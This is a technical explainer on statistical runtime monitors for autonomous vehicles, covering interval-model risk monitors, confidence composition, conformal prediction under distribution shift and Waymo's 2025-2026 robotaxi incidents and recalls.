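The lemma has two conditions. The first is that the model has the right states and observations, which includes the next state depending only on the current one. The second is that the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

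Even when both conditions hold, the lemma compares the monitor only with the ideal monitor. In the example with *p* = 0.3, the ideal monitor reports a risk of 0.56. If engineers set the threshold at 0.6, both monitors allow the landing, even though a vehicle is more likely than not to cross.

### Learning the intervals

The program learns from simulated landings that record the true positions, which are hidden only during operation. Engineers list the possible states and use their knowledge of physics to decide which transitions can happen. Every uncertain probability starts with an interval from ε to 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. Suppose the simulations visit a state *N* times and a certain next state follows *k* times. The program then replaces the bounds *l* and *u* by

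*l*′ = (*nl* + *k*)/(*n* + *N*) and *u*′ = (*nu* + *k*)/(*n* + *N*)

Here *n* is the number of visits that the old interval counts for. The program keeps a larger and a smaller value of *n*. When new data contradict the old interval, it uses the smaller value so that it corrects mistakes faster.

The rule comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, who also tried a standard statistical method, Hoeffding's inequality. The table compares the two for a transition that happens in 20% of visits. It uses the values ε = 0.0001 and *n* = 10 from the 2022 study:

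| Visits | Interval from the updating rule | Interval from Hoeffding's inequality (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.1998 to 0.2008 | 0.184 to 0.216 |

The updating rule gives much narrower intervals, which converge to the true probabilities as the data grows without limit. But the lemma applies only if the interval contains the true probability now, and the rule doesn't guarantee this. Suilen and colleagues accept that an interval may miss the true probability and rely on later data to correct it. But more data can also make a miss more likely, because the interval's width shrinks as 1/*N* while the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√*N*. If the true probability is 0.2, the interval contains it about 63% of the time after 100 visits and only 9% of the time after 10,000. By then the interval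 usually misses by less than 0.01, so the monitor may understate the risk only slightly, but the lemma no longer applies.

Hoeffding's inequality would give a guarantee with a stated confidence. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, use learned intervals with this kind of guarantee to bound how well a controller, such as a drone's, will perform in new conditions. To cover a landing model with 5,557 transitions at 99% confidence, engineers would have to make each interval about 1.6 times as wide as in the table, which would cause more false alarms. This guarantee also requires the true probabilities to stay the same, whereas Suilen and colleagues could adapt the updating rule to probabilities that change.

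Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, chose guaranteed intervals for a related problem, in which engineers know how the system moves but not how often its perception is wrong. They use labelled data to calculate an interval for the probability of each perception report in each state, and all the intervals contain the true values at a chosen confidence level. During operation, their program tracks a set of possible distributions over the hidden states and blocks any action that might be too risky under at least one of them.

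In one example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. It then receives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. After this report, the probability of state 1 is between 0.54 and 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and must be safe with a probability of at least 0.6, the program blocks it, because the probability could be as low as 0.54. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples possible distributions, has no such guarantee.

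### Simulating where the risk is unclear

Ordinary simulations visit some states thousands of times and others hardly ever, so the intervals for rare situations stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore use conformance testing to decide where the program needs more data. The program generates test sequences of observations and calculates the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow for each. In the "near runway" example, the gap between the two risks is 0.31. If the average gap is below a chosen limit, learning stops. Otherwise, the program picks the sequences with large gaps, samples hidden states that could have produced them, and runs new simulations from those states. Engineers need a simulator for this because they can't start a real aircraft in the middle of a near-collision.

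In one test with two robots, this refinement let the program learn an equally good monitor while exploring about a third fewer states. In a landing model with 1,170 states, it made little difference. A small gap means that the allowed models give similar risk estimates, but those estimates can all be wrong in the same way.

### Comparisons with other monitors

The researchers tested their monitor on landing aircraft, robots that had to avoid each other, and the board game snakes and ladders, where the "violation" was reaching the last square. They knew the true model in each case, so they could calculate what the ideal monitor would report. They compared the interval monitor with three others:

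- a hidden Markov model with point estimates taken from the observed frequencies
- a regression that predicts the risk directly from the observations
- a neural network combined with conformal prediction, a method of putting error bounds on predictions

When the program had all the state variables, the interval monitor missed dangers less often than the ideal monitor at every threshold. It raised only modestly more false alarms, except in the largest landing model.

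In one of the robot tests, the point-estimate monitor understated the risk for almost half the sequences, as expected when errors go in both directions. Most of these errors were small. To show that they can be large, the researchers built a model with states that simulations rarely reach. In that model, the point-estimate monitor rated some very risky sequences as nearly safe because it had estimated their probabilities from a handful of visits. The interval monitor overstated the risk for such sequences because its intervals were still wide. The intervals therefore help most in rare situations, where the updating rule has had little chance to make them too narrow.

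The regression was less accurate and missed more dangers. The monitor with conformal prediction was very inaccurate, but Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its being designed for systems without random movement. The result is therefore weak evidence about conformal prediction in general.

The team gives times for a robot model with 2,161 states and sequences of 12 observations:

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
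|---|---|---|
| Intervals, with refinement | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Intervals, without refinement | 220 s | 20 ms |
| Point estimates | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction | 345 s (on a graphics processor) | 1.6 ms |

The interval monitor was by far the slowest in operation, at 20 milliseconds, but that is fast enough for a decision the aircraft makes a few times a second. The researchers hadn't tried to optimise its speed.

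### Missing variables and larger models

The researchers also withheld some state variables from the learning program, which breaks the lemma's first condition. In the resulting coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor understated the risk for some sequences and, at some thresholds, missed more dangers than the ideal monitor. The point-estimate monitor understated the risk for more sequences, and the regression missed far more dangers.

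More data can't correct this kind of error. Suppose half the drivers at an airport are in a hurry and cross at 50% of their opportunities, while the others cross at 10%. A model that leaves out the type of driver learns a crossing probability of 0.3, and its interval narrows around that value. But if a driver has just crossed, the probability that this driver is in a hurry is 5/6, and the probability that they cross at the next opportunity is 0.43. The coarse monitor still uses 0.3, however many landings it has learned from. This is Seshia's problem of unknown variables again. Wider intervals would help only if engineers knew how much to widen them.

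None of the monitors came close to the ideal one on the two largest landing models, which had 10,760 and 21,520 states and were tested on sequences of 125 observations. The program didn't finish learning the full version of the larger model within 12 hours, so the researchers could evaluate only a coarse version of it. They suspect the monitors did poorly because learning was allowed to stop too early and violations were too rare in the simulations. The interval monitor still avoided understating the risk on these models, but a monitor can do that by rating most landings as dangerous. The good results for landing aircraft therefore come only from a much less detailed model of the runway.

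### Checking the intervals during operation

The learned intervals may be wrong, so engineers would want to know when the traffic stops fitting them. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets imaginary money against the model. If the model is right, the expected profit on each bet must be zero or less. The monitor starts with 1 unit and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If the model is right, the probability of an alarm is at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs.

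For vehicles that cross with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, one permitted bet returns 5/3 of the stake if the vehicle crosses and 5/7 if it doesn't. The expected return equals the stake at *p* = 0.3 and is less at lower values. If vehicles really cross half the time, the money grows by about 9% per vehicle and reaches 20 times the initial stake after about 34 vehicles. The airport would have to record whether each vehicle crossed. An alarm after 34 vehicles comes too late for the current landing, so this monitor can only protect later ones.

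That bet is the best one if the true probability is 0.5, but the monitor isn't given the true probability. Kurečka and colleagues measured how much learning to bet delays detection, using a simulation of an agent moving along a line in an unexpected wind. A monitor given the wind in advance needed about 130 steps to detect that the model was wrong. One that learned separately for each position needed about 2,100, because it didn't use the fact that the wind was the same everywhere. A third combined the evidence from all positions and needed about 350.

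A monitor that checks only how often the model's predictions come true can miss an error completely. In the simulation, the wind helped the agent in one direction and hindered it in the other, so when the agent went both ways equally often, the average success rate was exactly what the model predicted. A monitor at an airport could likewise miss that vehicles cross more often than expected in the morning and less often in the afternoon, unless it also takes the time of day into account.

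## An underwater vehicle: how confident to be that the assumptions hold

An airport can record whether a vehicle crossed the runway, but often nobody can directly observe whether an assumption holds. Suppose a robotic underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline for cracks, and its safety proof assumes that it turns as its model predicts. A stuck fin would break this assumption. If no sensor reports the state of the fins, the only sign is a slow turn, and a noisy compass can produce the same readings. A monitor can then report only the probability that the assumption still holds.

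Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, deal with such cases in three steps:

1. They verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula that says which combination of them is enough for safety.
2. They give each assumption a monitor that reports a confidence, which is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the assumption holds.
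3. They combine these confidences into a single confidence that the guarantee applies.

The formula for the underwater vehicle is A₁ ∧ A₂, which means both assumptions must hold. For a machine with two redundant sensors, the formula could be A₁ ∨ A₂, because one working sensor is enough.

### Making 0.9 mean 90%

A monitor is calibrated if its confidences match how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption should hold in 90% of the moments when the monitor reports 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues correct poorly calibrated monitors with Platt scaling, a standard method that converts each confidence into odds, takes the logarithm, and applies a linear function. The function is fitted to recorded runs in which the engineers know whether the assumption held. If it halves the logarithm, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.9 becomes 0.75.

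Calibration alone is not enough. If an assumption holds 70% of the time, a monitor that always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning when the assumption fails. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

Overconfidence is also measured separately, because it can hide a danger, whereas underconfidence causes a false alarm. Engineers can give overconfidence more weight when they fit the linear function.

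### Combining the confidences

Suppose two assumptions must both hold, and their calibrated monitors give them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If engineers know nothing about the dependence, they can add the failure probabilities, as *ScenicProver* does. The probability that at least one assumption fails is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so both hold with probability at least 0.85. For five assumptions at 0.95 each, the probability is about 0.77 under independence, and the lower bound without it is 0.75. For twenty, these values are about 0.36 and 0, so dependence matters much more when there are many assumptions.

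When both assumptions must hold, treating them as independent is conservative if their violations share a cause. If a strong current tends to break both at once, the failures overlap, and the probability that both hold can be as high as 0.90, so the product of 0.855 is too cautious. The product is too high only if the failures tend to happen at different times, and in this example by at most 0.005. Ruchkin and colleagues write the opposite, that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of violations.

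A shared cause of failure is dangerous when one working sensor is enough. With the same two confidences, independent sensors would both fail with probability 0.005, but if murky water makes both fail, that probability can be as high as 0.05. The monitors can also share a cause of error. Both of the underwater vehicle's monitors use the same heading and distance readings, so a faulty sensor could make both confidences too high, and multiplying them wouldn't correct the error.

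The researchers compared five ways of combining confidences:

- the product
- a weighted average, which gives more weight to the monitor whose reports vary less
- the product raised to the power of the number of assumptions, which is deliberately cautious and turns 0.855 into 0.73
- logistic regression, which fits a formula to recorded pairs of confidences
- a Bayesian estimate, updated at each step according to how often such a pair of confidences occurred when both assumptions held

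Separate teams can develop monitors for the first three, but the last two require recordings of all the monitors together. The average is hard to justify when both assumptions must hold. With equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.5 average about 0.73, but the probability that both hold can't exceed 0.5.

### A bound on the combined error

Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the confidences they report. Ruchkin and colleagues proved that the average calibration error of the product is at most the larger of 4*e*₁*e*₂ and

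σ₁σ₂ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂

If both monitors are off by at most 0.05 and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the bound is 0.12. If both standard deviations are 0.4, because the monitors often jump between very high and very low confidence, the bound rises to 0.26. The bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

The proof covers only two assumptions. It also requires, among other things, that they are independent at any given value of the combined confidence.

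So far the bound concerns the assumptions, but engineers want to know about safety, and a vehicle may stay safe after an assumption fails. Using the monitor to estimate safety therefore adds an error of at most the probability that the vehicle stays safe when the assumptions don't hold. In the underwater study that probability was 6%, which would raise a bound of 0.12 to 0.18. The extra error can only make the monitor underestimate the chance of safety, because the proof ensures safety whenever the assumptions hold.

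### The vehicle and a car on a hill

A neural network steers the underwater vehicle, which has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline, within range of its sonar, for the next 30 seconds. Assumption A₁ is that the vehicle's current distance and heading are among those for which verification succeeded. The monitor for A₁ keeps many guesses about the vehicle's position, reweights them after each reading, and calculates how much of the weight lies in the verified region. Assumption A₂ is that the vehicle's motion and measurements are consistent with the model. Its monitor checks whether the model could have produced the last four readings.

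The researchers ran 194 simulations in which the vehicle headed towards the pipeline and had to turn sharply. It started 12 to 22 metres away, sometimes outside the verified region, and had a 33% chance of a stuck fin. They evaluated the monitors' predictions during the first 20 seconds of each run.

Their other study used 2,002 simulations of the "mountain car", a standard test in which a weak car must first drive up one hill to gain enough speed for the opposite one. The car has 110 steps to reach the top. A₁ concerned its starting position and sensor errors, and A₂ said that the hill was the less steep of two possible hills. The table shows how well each method predicted safety:

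| Method | Vehicle: calibration error | Vehicle: discrimination | Car: calibration error | Car: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of A₁ alone | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Monitor of A₂ alone | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Weighted average | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Squared product | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
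| Bayesian estimate | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Logistic regression was the best calibrated, although the product equalled it for the car. For the underwater vehicle, the Bayesian estimate was by far the best at distinguishing safe moments from unsafe ones, but it was the worst calibrated for the car. The product did best among the methods that need no joint recordings, but for the underwater vehicle it was hardly better than the monitor of A₁ alone. The car study therefore gives stronger evidence for combining monitors.

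The product was also overconfident. The researchers sorted its confidences into ten ranges, and in the worst range it overstated safety by about 0.18 in both studies. When they gave overconfidence more weight, the product understated the vehicle's safety by at least 0.08 in every range, but its calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. The change hardly helped for the car, because the monitor of A₂ became more overconfident when it reported 0.9 or more. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for the final decision about safety.

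### When faults become more common

Calibration also depends on how often the assumptions fail. Suppose the engineers calibrate a monitor on dives in which a fin sticks 1% of the time. When the readings fit a stuck fin and a free one equally well, the monitor correctly reports a confidence of 0.99 that the fin is free. The operator then sends the vehicle to waters full of old fishing nets, where a fin sticks in a third of dives. The same readings now justify a confidence of about 0.67, but the monitor still reports 0.99.

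The monitor is therefore most overconfident when faults have become common, which is when the operator needs it most. Recalibrating it requires recordings from the new waters, which don't exist at first. Using a range for each probability, as for the landing aircraft, would help only if the range included the new failure rate. In a fleet, one such change can also make every vehicle's monitor overconfident at once, as the section on Waymo's robotaxis discusses.

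### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of statistical guarantee. It bounds the error of a prediction without requiring a proof about the vehicle's motion or estimates of how likely each fault is.

Suppose a program predicts how close the vehicle will come to the pipeline in the next 30 seconds. In 99 earlier dives, the engineers recorded how much closer the vehicle came than predicted, and the 90th smallest of these errors was 4 metres. If the next dive is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being at most 4 metres. If the program predicts a distance of 15 metres, the vehicle will stay at least 11 metres away with 90% probability. If it predicts 13 metres, the bound falls to 9 metres, which is below the 10-metre limit, so the monitor raises an alarm.

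Kapoor and colleagues used the same rule to set the threshold for their picture monitor. The rule works with any prediction program, but a bad one leads to large margins. It requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. If they aren't exchangeable, the 90% is no longer guaranteed. Li and colleagues note that a test for a shift in the data can refute the assumption of exchangeability.

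Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is only an average over all dives. If one dive in nine takes place in a strong current, the bound could hold in 95% of the calm dives and only 50% of the dives in a strong current.

### Allowing for a limited shift

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) widens the bound to cover new conditions that differ from the old ones by at most a stated amount ε. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. With this measure, the paper's formula amounts to adding ε to the required success rate. For the 99 dives and ε = 0.05, the engineers would use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

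If ε is 0.1, they would need the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist. The researchers point out that this measure gives no usable bound once the shift is as large as the allowed failure rate. A shift of that size could consist entirely of errors larger than any on record.

In the researchers' first test, a simulated F-16 fighter had to stay above 60 feet. The random variation in its altitude had a standard deviation of 3.5 feet instead of the original 3. The target was a bound that holds in 80% of runs. With an estimated shift of 0.142 and 2,000 earlier runs, the robust method uses the 1,885th smallest error, while the non-robust method uses the 1,601st. When the researchers applied both methods directly to the margin by which the aircraft meets its specification, only the robust one reached the target.

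*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to swarms of drones. Lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%, produced an estimated shift of 0.172 for one drone in a swarm of five, which used up most of the allowed failure rate of 0.2. The ordinary method again fell short of the 80% target, and the robust method met it. A check took about 0.05 seconds for five drones and 0.09 seconds for ten, not counting the prediction itself.

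Both teams estimated ε from runs in the new conditions, which an operator doesn't have when the conditions first change. They suggest engineers can also treat ε as a setting to adjust. But if the real shift is larger than the chosen value, the guarantee fails as it does for the ordinary method.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a safety override when the worst case within such a bound violates the specification.

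### Measuring the new conditions

An operator may be able to measure what has changed. In *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a vehicle observes a quantity such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial prediction errors typical of that density. The planner calculates its margins from these errors and adds an extra margin because the generative model isn't perfect.

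The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, and the observed quantity was the obstacles' sideways speed. The model learned from five shifted environments and was tested on these and five others. With the extra margin, the bounds reached their 90% target in all ten, and the vehicle almost never collided. With margins from the original data, the vehicle often collided if it planned its path only once. Constant replanning prevented many of these collisions even where the bounds had failed, so a good safety record doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

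This approach helps only with changes that the chosen quantity reflects. The extra margin also has to come from data for the same conditions or similar ones. Planning took less than half a second per step, but the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might have to replan less often.

### Learning from mistakes during operation

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require new data to resemble old data. It adjusts the allowed failure rate after every prediction, as Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, explain:

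α_next = α_now + γ(α − *e*)

Here α is the target failure rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and *e* is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a failure lowers the current rate by 0.018, which widens the next bound, and a success raises the rate by 0.002. Nine successes cancel one failure, so in the long run 10% of the bounds fail, whatever the environment does.

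This guarantee doesn't limit when the failures happen. If the sea is calm and the next 200 bounds all hold, the current rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 and the bounds become narrow. If a storm then arrives, 28 bounds in a row could fail before the rate reaches zero and the method treats every outcome as possible. Rahaman and colleagues object to adaptive methods because a guarantee about the average over time doesn't make any particular journey safe.

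Wu and colleagues raise a different objection, that the rule treats a near miss the same as a catastrophe. In their version, a failed bound counts for more if the system also violated its safety limit, in proportion to how serious the violation was. They report that violations were rarer and less serious than under the standard rule. The method still can't respond to a serious violation until one has happened.

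Changing the margins can also change the data. If one vehicle keeps a greater distance, others may move differently in response, and the earlier errors no longer describe their motion. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a further margin to allow for this possible shift.

### Detecting the change itself

Engineers can also test continuously whether conditions have changed. *WATCH* (2025) builds on conformal test martingales, which track the winnings from imaginary bets that new data do not resemble the old. Kurečka and colleagues' monitor uses similar bets against a model. The standard version of these martingales ranks each new observation among all earlier ones, so after a change, the new observations soon make up a large part of the comparison group and begin to look normal.

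Another version avoids this by comparing everything with a fixed set of reference data, but it loses money during long quiet periods and then has to win it back. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the starting money among many bettors who begin at different times, so one who starts just after the change has no losses to win back. In tests with artificial data and corrupted photographs, this detected changes two to five times faster when they came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. The chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the monitor runs.

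Liu and colleagues also proved that some delay in detecting a change is unavoidable. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the quiet period before the change. During that delay, the vehicle relies on bounds that may no longer hold.

The limit on false alarms also holds only if the observations are independent, and sonar readings taken a second apart are closely related, so a few unusual but harmless readings in a row could look like a lasting change. Engineers could give the monitor one observation per dive instead, but it would need several dives to detect that the water had changed.

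## Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026: assumptions that failed on the road

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When a car meets a situation its software can't handle, the car has to respond by itself or ask a remote employee for help. Between December 2025 and November 2026, such situations led to traffic jams, several recalls and a ban from California's freeways.

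After each incident, engineers need to extend the model if the software had no category for the situation, improve the car's perception if the category existed but the car did not recognise the situation at the time, or change the fallback if the car recognised the situation but responded inadequately.

### What Waymo has published

Waymo's California permits cover a defined operational design domain. Waymo sent the California Public Utilities Commission a letter with a statement and map of the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved on 21 November 2025. Waymo also says in its recall filings that it uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from certain conditions. In those filings, it doesn't describe a general method for detecting when a car is leaving its domain, such as the learned monitor for the taxiing aircraft, or claim a formal guarantee.

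Waymo bases its case for safety on crash statistics. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported its claim to be safer. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reported that the company's figure was 95% by November 2026. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but a car that blocks an ambulance, or drives through a construction site without hitting anyone, doesn't appear in crash statistics.

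### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation caused a power failure that put out the traffic lights in about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. The company had introduced these checks when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and cars waited in traffic for answers.

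CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The county transportation agency SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

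The software had a category for dark signals, and the cars recognised them. The problem was the fallback, which relied on the assumption that few cars would need help at the same time. A single car can't check this assumption, but the company can by measuring how long requests for help wait. If the wait grows, the company can tell cars to park before they reach the next dark junction. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over, but by then many were already stuck.

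### Why enough staff for an ordinary day are too few

At a hearing in January 2026, a lawyer for Waymo called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, as SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reported. The following calculation is therefore only an illustration. It uses two reported figures, a fleet of 2,500 cars and about 70 remote staff on duty for all cities, and the other numbers are invented.

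Suppose each car sends a question once an hour on average, and an answer takes one minute. The staff then receive about 42 questions a minute and can answer 70. If the cars send their questions independently, the number per minute rarely differs much from 42, and only about one question in 25,000 has to wait, according to a standard queueing formula.

Suppose a blackout affects 400 of the cars, and each sends a question after every five minutes of driving. These cars send 80 questions a minute and the other 2,100 send 35, for a total of 115. The staff can answer only 70, so the backlog grows by 45 a minute at first, then levels off because a waiting car doesn't send new questions. By then each question waits about four and a half minutes, and roughly half the 400 cars are standing still at any moment. If all cities share one queue, a car in Phoenix waits just as long.

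The 28 spare staff were more than enough for random variation around an average of 42, but they don't help when a single cause raises the average. Redundant sensors have the same weakness when murky water can disable them all at once.

Real delays could be longer than in this example. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car may be unable to move even after it has its answer. Staff would have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspected that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have, but made clear that this was speculation.

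The blackout may also have cut the cars off from remote staff. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, but Waymo mentioned only the backlog. Both problems may have contributed. Either way, the blackout made the cars need help and also made that help harder to get.

### What critics and the company concluded

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules on remote operations,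 including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both wanted extra permit requirements for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size.

Smith objects to how the car behaves while it waits. A car that needs no driver is supposed to reach a reasonably safe state by itself when something goes wrong. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for that state, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably still depends on a person. By contrast, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, that regulators had required the connection, and that less human involvement would make the cars safer.

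Waymo apologised for the disruption and for being hard to reach that evening. It also began sending its cars information about power outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. In the example above, if each of the 400 cars drove for 20 minutes between questions instead of five, the total would fall to 55 questions a minute, and about 3% of them would wait, typically for a few seconds.

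This is a better remedy than hiring staff for the worst day, but it removes a check. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't separate those that staff confirmed from those the cars made alone, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are without confirmation. Outage information also helps with only one shared cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's holiday celebrations on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked for state standards for major events and emergencies.

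California also requires operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when emergency officials order it, to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Operators can meet the second deadline only if their cars can leave without individual help from staff.

### Water that the car had detected

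On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software.

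Here too, the software had a category for the danger, and the car recognised it in time to slow down. Slowing down was an inadequate response because deep water can be unsafe to drive through at any speed. The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. One possible reason is that a car stopped on a fast road may be hit from behind. When the depth of the water is uncertain, the software has to balance that risk against the risk of driving into deep water.

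The car may have had enough time to stop. A car that brakes evenly from 40 to 20 miles per hour has already covered three-quarters of the distance it needs to stop. The filing doesn't give the reduced speed, but if the car had slowed by half before the water, it would have needed only a third more braking distance to stop.

Waymo changed its operating rules the same day. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and its maps to exclude more conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. In the terms used earlier, it replaced a weak assumption with a stronger one. The old assumption, that the car stops before deep water, allows driving in the rain but depends on a correct decision at the last moment. The new one, that no car uses the road in heavy rain, can be checked before the journey starts, but it also rules out driving there on the many rainy days when the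 road doesn't flood.

The new limits don't seem to have been strict enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Suspending service meant that Waymo didn't have to rely on the cars to decide whether to enter floodwater.

### Closed ramps and lanes

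The freeway incidents are harder to classify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles.

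In Phoenix the cars didn't recognise the closures, so they didn't respond to them. A monitor that relied on the same perception would also have missed them. But the closures were planned, so the company could have known about them without any camera. In the Bay Area, according to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or done both. In the second case, the car has the right information but still makes the wrong choice.

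The 13 incidents happened on only three days. All the cars run similar software, so a closure that misleads one will probably mislead the next. Each car's software might assign a 99% probability to the lane being open, and every car at that closure could still be wrong. This is the fleet-wide overconfidence mentioned in the section on the underwater vehicle. Comparing the cars with one another wouldn't reveal it, and neither would thousands of correct decisions at other construction sites.

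One advantage of a fleet over a single vehicle is that the company can warn the other cars as soon as the first one makes a mistake. This requires a person or program to notice the mistake within minutes, and a car that has wrongly classified a lane as open won't report it.

Waymo's remedy, which reached all its driverless cars by 29 June, addressed several of these problems. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, so the car no longer has to be certain before it responds. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. But if several cars enter the same zone, their requests for help will arrive together, as they did in the blackout.

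Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and more incidents followed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. If software treats such patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, overtaking them looks reasonable. A better camera wouldn't help, because the software would still lack a category for vehicles that deliberately hold back traffic.

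The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything. Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

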